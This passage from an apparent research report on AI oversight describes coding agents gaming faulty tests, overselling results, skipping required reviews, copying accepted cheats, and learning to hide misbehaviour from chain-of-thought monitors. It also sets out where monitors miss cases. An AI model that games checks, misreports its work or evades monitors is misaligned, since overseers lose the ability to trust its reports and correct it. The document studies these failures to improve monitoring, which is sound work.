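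Biologists describe such changes with the *Price equation*. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, $w$ is the attempt's score and $\bar{w}$ is the average score. For subtle cheating in the first round this gives 0.0085/0.476, a rise of 1.8 percentage points. The trait spreads whenever attempts that have it score above average, whatever the reason.

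*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models. It starts with a simulation of 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions each. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became less common.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Neither prediction is specifically about monitors, but a model that works out what graders reward could also take account of what a monitor penalises.

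Experiments with real models have produced something like the pattern in the table. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a *chain of thought*, often reveals a plan to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, reports experiments in which a monitor read the reasoning and its assessment became part of the training reward. Light training with this reward produced more capable and better aligned agents, but under heavier training the agents still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

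Models may learn to conceal reward hacking even when the grader cannot see their reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal their hacking when the penalty depended only on their final actions. The concealment carried over to tasks they had not trained on.

### OpenAI's accidental test

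In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning of several models during training. It found the mistake with a new system that scans training runs for this problem. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes for three of its models.

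OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores. A measure of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same result on this measure.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's account. Its reviewer mostly agreed with the account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but described damage that these checks would miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts across all of training, and the grader penalises it only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, while its reasoning about everything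 else stayed just as informative. Developers would then lose a rare piece of evidence about the model without any change in the average.

The reviewer thought it about 3 per cent likely that the models had learned to suppress something of this sort, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the worry the news would otherwise have caused. OpenAI also ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected attempts than any released model had, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare admissions might disappear under less pressure. The incident therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large loss of monitorability but little evidence about a narrow one. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier finding that heavy pressure causes concealment.

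### Releasing the version with the fewest flags

A developer who never trains a model on a monitor's output can still select for behaviour the monitor misses by using that output to choose between versions. Suppose one version misbehaves in 2 per cent of test sessions and the monitor catches 80 per cent of these, so it flags 1.6 per cent of sessions. Another version misbehaves in 4 per cent of sessions, but the monitor catches only 30 per cent of these, so it flags 1.2 per cent. A developer who chooses the version with fewer flagged sessions will release the one that misbehaves twice as often.

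This is more likely if a model recognises tests and behaves better when it thinks it is being evaluated. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

However, choosing among a handful of finished versions shapes behaviour much less than millions of graded attempts do, and optimising against tests can also produce real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce one known fault in a model at a time, such as deception or flattery. The agents repeatedly chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and checked the result on public safety tests. The best methods reduced all ten faults the study covered.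 They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

If the agents had only learned to pass the particular tests, most of the improvement should have disappeared on other tests. But all ten faults were ones researchers already knew how to measure. Nobody can write a second test for a fault they haven't recognised, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

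### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Vaid studied what agents do when they can see the results of a check on other agents' work. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so a correct solution could not pass. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

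In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the check had accepted it. These are the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, from several separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
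| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves. Agents were less likely to copy a cheat when it was rejected than when it was accepted. However, they could still see working code in the record that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

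This differs from how spammers adapt. The agents copied a method they had seen, and Vaid's results don't show that they disguised it better after a rejection. The effect also weakened when agents could no longer see the cheat. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, had not changed, so the experience remained only in the text.

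Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

An agent that knows it is being monitored can change its behaviour before the monitor rejects anything. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI told agents a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning. Whatever the cause, a monitor that reads reasoning then has less to examine.

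### Learning about graders from documents

Later models may also learn about detection from what people write about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such text can change behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, from different stages of one training run, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set this was reversed. They then gave the models a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

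| Stage of training | Broke the promise, if the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had read about the grader. This comparison uses only two versions and one task, but Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations. In these, the models on average sided more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so later versions probably hadn't simply become more suggestible.

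The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo has probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately used many training documents with the same message, whereas articles about monitoring make up a tiny part of ordinary training data. Their experiment therefore shows that text about graders can change behaviour, but not that published accounts of monitoring have already done so. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could also pass the habit on directly, rather than through published text.

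### What the UK's tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before release, calls a model *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

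One of these properties is the need to write things down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still find this hard over tens of thousands of words. When a monitor in a simulated test could see only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did. The developers' findings agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for Astra.

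None of this shows that detection caused the decline. A more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down, even if no monitor's verdict influenced its training. Spammers adopted language models because they had become available, and the decline here may likewise come from new capabilities. The tests also measure what models can do, often when instructed to, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

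### How agents differ from spammers

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent already produces, so how often it produces the subtler behaviour by chance matters more than the switching cost $k$ in the earlier model. That cost has no direct equivalent in training, because an agent doesn't buy tools to evade detection. If the rate of subtle cheating had started at zero in the first table, it would have stayed there, and the monitor would have worked.

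Spammers also vary, so crude and clever spam coexisted for years. Copies of a model, however, share the same weights and tend to share the same blind spots. Suppose a monitor has a 90 per cent chance of recognising an offender's method. Among 1,000 offenders with independent methods, it will miss about 100. If the offenders are 1,000 copies of one model, all using the same method, it has a 90 per cent chance of catching them all and a 10 per cent chance of missing them all. On average the monitor misses 100 in both cases, but when it fails on the copies, it misses ten times as many. Real copies vary somewhat, since they work on different tasks and see different text. A monitor built from the same model may also share the agent's blind spots.

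Developers have an advantage that Hotmail lacked. Spammers could open Hotmail accounts and test the filter as often as they liked, whereas developers largely decide what reaches an agent through the reward, the working record and the training data. That control is imperfect, as the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Developers can also rerun training from the same starting point without the monitor's verdicts, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. No email provider could do that with spammers, which is why the evidence on whether filters changed spammers' behaviour is so indirect.

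### Whether to train on what a monitor flags

The main reason to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training is that developers also use the monitor to measure how the model behaves. Once training has reduced the number of flags, a low count could mean that the model behaves well or that it misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. *CoT Monitoring* warns that it is hard to tell when reasoning has become misleading, and suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement to keep the reasoning informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also ask developers to consider how their decisions affect what monitors can see.

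But leaving a known fault in a model harms the people who use it, and work by Chen and colleagues suggests that developers can correct many such faults rather than just hide them. Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding models for informative reasoning made their behaviour easier to predict, including in models whose monitorability had already degraded. Whether the gain survives further training is unknown. If penalties on final actions can also teach concealment, keeping monitors of reasoning out of the reward offers only partial protection, which is why Redwood's reviewer warns against concentrating on that one rule.

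The danger seems greatest when heavy training penalises what a model admits in its reasoning, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop admitting it. When a monitor flags models exploiting a faulty test, the developer can often repair the test instead of penalising the model. In the first example, subtle cheating spread because it earned 0.9 points when honesty earned 0.5. If a repaired test gave cheats nothing, both forms of cheating would die out, including the subtle form that the monitor hardly ever catches.

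For faults that have no such repair, a developer could train against one monitor and keep a second, based on different evidence, out of the reward. If the first monitor's flags fall and the second's don't, the model has probably learned to misbehave in ways the first doesn't detect. But each time the developer discards a version of the model because the second monitor flagged it, they also select for misbehaviour that the second monitor misses, so it gradually becomes a less independent check.

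## AI agents: estimating the misbehaviour no monitor flagged

A developer that trains against one monitor and keeps another in reserve still sees only what the monitors flag. To learn how often its agents misbehave, it also has to estimate how much misbehaviour both monitors miss. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published figures from real coding work that can be used to attempt such an estimate.

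### Two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce used language models to judge about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

The judges looked for two behaviours. *Overselling success* means presenting the work to the user as better than the evidence supports, for example by saying that all the tests pass after deleting one that failed. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, such as by merging code without a required review. This counts even if the agent admits to skipping the review.

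Zhang's team gave the judge a rubric, or set of instructions, for each behaviour. Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a short description and some examples, and the team corrected it by hand. They tried it on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with their own labels on a small set of sessions. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team revised the rubric again after reading the disagreements. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

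A case was severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production.

| | Public data: sessions | Public data: severe | Transluce: sessions | Transluce: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 1.9% | 3,671 | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 4,788 | 1.8% | 3,627 | 0.1% |

At the public rate, Transluce's own traffic would have contained about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion, so chance doesn't explain the gap, but differences in the work might. Many sessions had no review for an agent to evade. If only half of the public sessions involved some kind of check, the rate among those would be 3.8 per cent. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public data, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Neither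 collection gives a general rate for coding agents.

### How far 1.9 per cent could understate the truth

Zhang's team particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among severe cases, and most of their checks helped to do so. Their rubric required the judge to treat anything the session left unclear as not severe. The sceptic reviewed only cases that the judge had flagged, so it could only remove cases.

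This was a sensible priority, because wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of innocent sessions would have produced about 49 false cases, roughly half of everything the judge found. But a judge that rarely raises false alarms may still miss a lot of misbehaviour, and Zhang does not report recall.

The possible size of the error is easy to work out. A rate of 1.9 per cent in 4,990 sessions is about 95 sessions. Suppose that 95 per cent of those flags are correct, which leaves 90 real cases, and that the judge catches half of all severe cases. There were then about 180, or 3.6 per cent of sessions. Both percentages are assumptions, and the one for recall matters much more:

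| Assumed recall | Severe cases in all | Missed | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 129 | 39 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 180 | 90 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 300 | 210 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 901 | 811 | 18% |

If precision were 80 per cent instead of 95, the estimate at 50 per cent recall would fall only from 3.6 to 3.0 per cent. Sampling error is small too, at roughly 1.5 to 2.3 per cent for the flagged rate. (That range treats sessions as independent, which is generous when one user produced almost half of the cases.)

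A single figure for recall may also be misleading. Zhang's team found it harder to catch agents that misled by omission, for example by calling work ready without mentioning that a required review never took place, because the judge has to check the whole session for something that isn't there. Suppose that 80 of the 90 real cases the judge caught were open breaches, of which it catches 80 per cent, and 10 were omissions, of which it catches 10 per cent. There were then 100 cases of each kind, and the total of 200 is 4.0 per cent of sessions. If recall had been measured only on open breaches and the 80 per cent figure applied to all 90 cases, the estimate would have been 2.3 per cent.

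### OpenAI's count of its own agents

OpenAI monitors far more sessions than Transluce examined. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's account from March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and passed suspicious ones to people. It covered tens of millions of runs in five months. OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, mainly from unusual or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

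No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

If the total was 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be one per 20,000 runs, almost 400 times lower than Zhang's rate for severe monitor evasion. The two organisations defined a serious case differently and monitored different agents doing different work, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved 400 times better.

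The absence of top-level alerts is also less informative than it seems. With perfect recall, no alerts in 20 million runs would mean there were probably no more than three cases that warranted one. If the monitor recognised only 10 per cent of such cases, there could have been up to 30. Nobody can measure the monitor's recall on real examples, because OpenAI hasn't found any.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as some they might have missed. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what employees notice, but employees tend to report the obvious cases. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, 100 of them obvious and 900 subtle. Employees report 30 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches all the obvious incidents and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. It has caught all 30 reported incidents,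 but its recall is 19 per cent (190 of 1,000).

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in open-ended real work. Its latest monitor had a perfect score on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but the company said the test was easier than real use in several respects. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that the monitoring's coverage was incomplete as of July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

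### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Researchers can avoid the question of recall by giving agents tasks in which misbehaviour can be identified without a classifier. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding problems from two existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written description. In some tasks one test expects a wrong answer, and in others two tests contradict each other. Agents are instructed to follow the description and to stop if they find a faulty test. An agent that passes must therefore have broken the instructions, whether or not a monitor would have noticed.

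In November 2026 Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used the simpler half of the benchmark on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. Vaid used similar tasks for the experiments on agents that copy each other's cheats. The rates depend heavily on the setting:

| Source | Model and setting | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
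| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, large projects, one wrong test | 76% |
| | GPT-5, large projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
| | The same, with an option to stop and ask for a person | 9% |
| | GPT-5, short problems, one wrong test | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Sonnet 5.5, short problems, one wrong test | 37% |
| | The same, told that an AI reviewer will read the session | 13% |
| | The same, told not to write code for particular tests | 2% |
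| Vaid | gpt-5.6-luna, alone | 7% |
| | gpt-5.6-luna, in a team, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |

Vaid traced the last difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. A developer who measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent and then deployed the same model in teams would have underestimated the rate almost fivefold.

These figures are also rates per impossible task, and most real tasks are possible. If one real task in 100 contained a test that no honest solution could pass, and an agent cheated on 22 per cent of those, it would cheat in this way on about 0.2 per cent of all tasks. That estimate doesn't depend on a monitor, but somebody would have to measure the share of real tasks with faulty tests. The estimate also leaves out every other kind of misbehaviour.

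The benchmark may be more useful for measuring recall, because every pass is a known cheat that the agent devised itself, unlike the planted violations in the earlier examples, which somebody had to invent. Zhong and colleagues gave sessions like these to two Claude models acting as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on short problems. On large projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. In some of the missed cases, the monitor had accepted a plausible reason the agent gave for its change.

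Newer monitors do better, at least on short problems. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, so we can be fairly confident that its recall on cheats of this kind is above 93 per cent. But all 55 were plain special cases, with code written to satisfy one particular test, and most came from the same model that was judging them. Real projects look more like the large ones, so assuming 50 per cent recall for Transluce's judge seems reasonable, though Opus 5 is newer than the models that Zhong and colleagues tested and may well do better.

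Ghosh also had the agent write a final report after each task on what it had changed, and the agent named the special case in all 55 reports. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. Developers could check for this with very little effort by asking a question at the end of each session, provided that they keep the answers out of the training reward.

### One average, several miss rates

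A monitor that does well on one kind of misbehaviour may do badly on another. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half innocent answers to the same tasks. The examples covered three types: safety and permission violations; sycophancy and bias, where a hint leads a model to abandon a correct answer; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how somebody will judge its work. These are the shares that four of the monitors missed when they gave only a yes-or-no verdict:

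| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% |

All four monitors are old and fairly cheap models, so their exact miss rates matter less than the differences. DeepSeek-V3 missed 17 per cent on average, but it almost never missed one type of misbehaviour and missed another a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini did worst on the type that the other three detected easily or fairly easily, so developers can't assume that every monitor is weak on the same types.

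A monitor can also have a low miss rate because it flags nearly everything. On specification gaming, the four monitors flagged 47 to 65 per cent of the innocent examples. If 2 per cent of real sessions contained specification gaming, fewer than 3 in 100 of DeepSeek-V3's flags would be correct.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise unsafe code. After training, it missed 0.3 per cent of unsafe code, down from 15 per cent, but 90 per cent of specification gaming in coding tasks, up from 43 per cent. In a workload with equal numbers of each, the overall share missed would have risen from 29 to 45 per cent. A developer who tested the model only on unsafe code would not have seen this increase.

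The benchmark probably underestimates how much misbehaviour monitors miss in real work. The researchers added a temptation to each task to get examples of specification gaming, and kept only cases where two reviewers agreed that the model had gamed the task. Real cases are often harder to classify.

### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

Rubrics and planted tests both require somebody to have thought of the misbehaviour first. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that searches for misbehaviour without needing a description of it. The tool splits each agent's session into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without the details of the task. It then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of agents is much more common than the others. A person looks at those actions and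 decides whether anything is wrong.

Using this method, the researchers found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite missing code. The benchmark's makers had left the original code where agents could find it, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, found it conspicuously often. After the makers fixed the flaw, that model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar exploit from another benchmark, it labelled the action routine and identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the flaw.

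Hodoscope also saves a lot of reading. The researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching one that clearly showed the misbehaviour:

| Data | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest model | 3 | 29 |

The tool only finds behaviour that differs between groups, so it would miss a flaw that every model exploits equally often. It also can't measure how common a behaviour is, because reviewers read the most unusual actions rather than a random sample. Once reviewers have found a behaviour, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor, which can then count it. Adding such descriptions made weaker judges somewhat more accurate on ImpossibleBench.

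### What people can find by reading at random

A random audit gives an estimate of the rate of misbehaviour, which can include behaviour that no rubric describes, provided the reader recognises it as wrong. An audit would also be practical for misbehaviour as common as Transluce found. Removing the 95 flagged sessions leaves 4,895. If the judge's recall was 50 per cent, people reading a random 500 of these would find about nine severe cases. They would then estimate that the judge missed 88 cases, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 40 to 170, and put its recall between 35 and 69 per cent. Reading the 500 sessions at 20 minutes each would take one person about a month.

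When misbehaviour is rare, reading unflagged runs to estimate how much a monitor missed takes too long to be practical. If OpenAI's monitor missed as many moderate cases as it flagged, one in 20,000 unflagged runs would contain one. To find nine, people would have to read about 180,000 runs, which would take 60,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Developers then have to rely more on planted tests and on searches like Hodoscope's, which find examples but don't show how common they are.

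Privacy is another obstacle to random audits. OpenAI shows human reviewers only the interactions its monitor flags as suspicious, and argues that this limits how much they read of other users' conversations. A random audit requires them to read ordinary conversations too. A company could start with its own staff's sessions, but Transluce's figures suggest that these may be a poor guide to the public's.

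Human readers also make mistakes. Zhang's team often couldn't tell from a session how much a skipped test mattered, because they didn't have the rest of the code. Auditors who can open the project and ask the user what happened should recognise more of the misbehaviour.

### What to publish about the residual

A developer can't report the number of violations it missed, but it can report what it did to estimate that number. The following invented example covers one million agent sessions:

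| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor read 980,000 sessions. The other 20,000 ran on local set-ups. |
| Flags | 4,000, of which reviewers confirmed 3,000 |
| Audited sample | People read 2,000 random unflagged sessions and found 4 violations. |
| Estimated misses | About 1,950, with a 95 per cent range of 500 to 5,000 |
| Recall by type, from planted cases | Skipped reviews 90%, overstated results 60%, omissions 20% |
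| Types nobody tested | Harm spread over several sessions; agents helping each other to break rules |

The range reflects only sampling error, so the developer should also report what share of planted violations the auditors recognised. The developer should report the 20,000 unread sessions separately. The rate from the other sessions may not apply to them, because people with unusual set-ups may also give agents unusual work.

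Reporting recall for each type of misbehaviour lets readers redo the calculation for a new model with a different mix of types. Readers also need to know how the terms were defined. Zhang published both rubrics in full, so anyone can see what the judge counted as severe and apply the same rubric to other data.

Untested types of misbehaviour have no estimate, and the range for the tested types excludes them. A developer that adds a test for an untested type next year may have to report more misbehaviour than before, even if its agents have improved.
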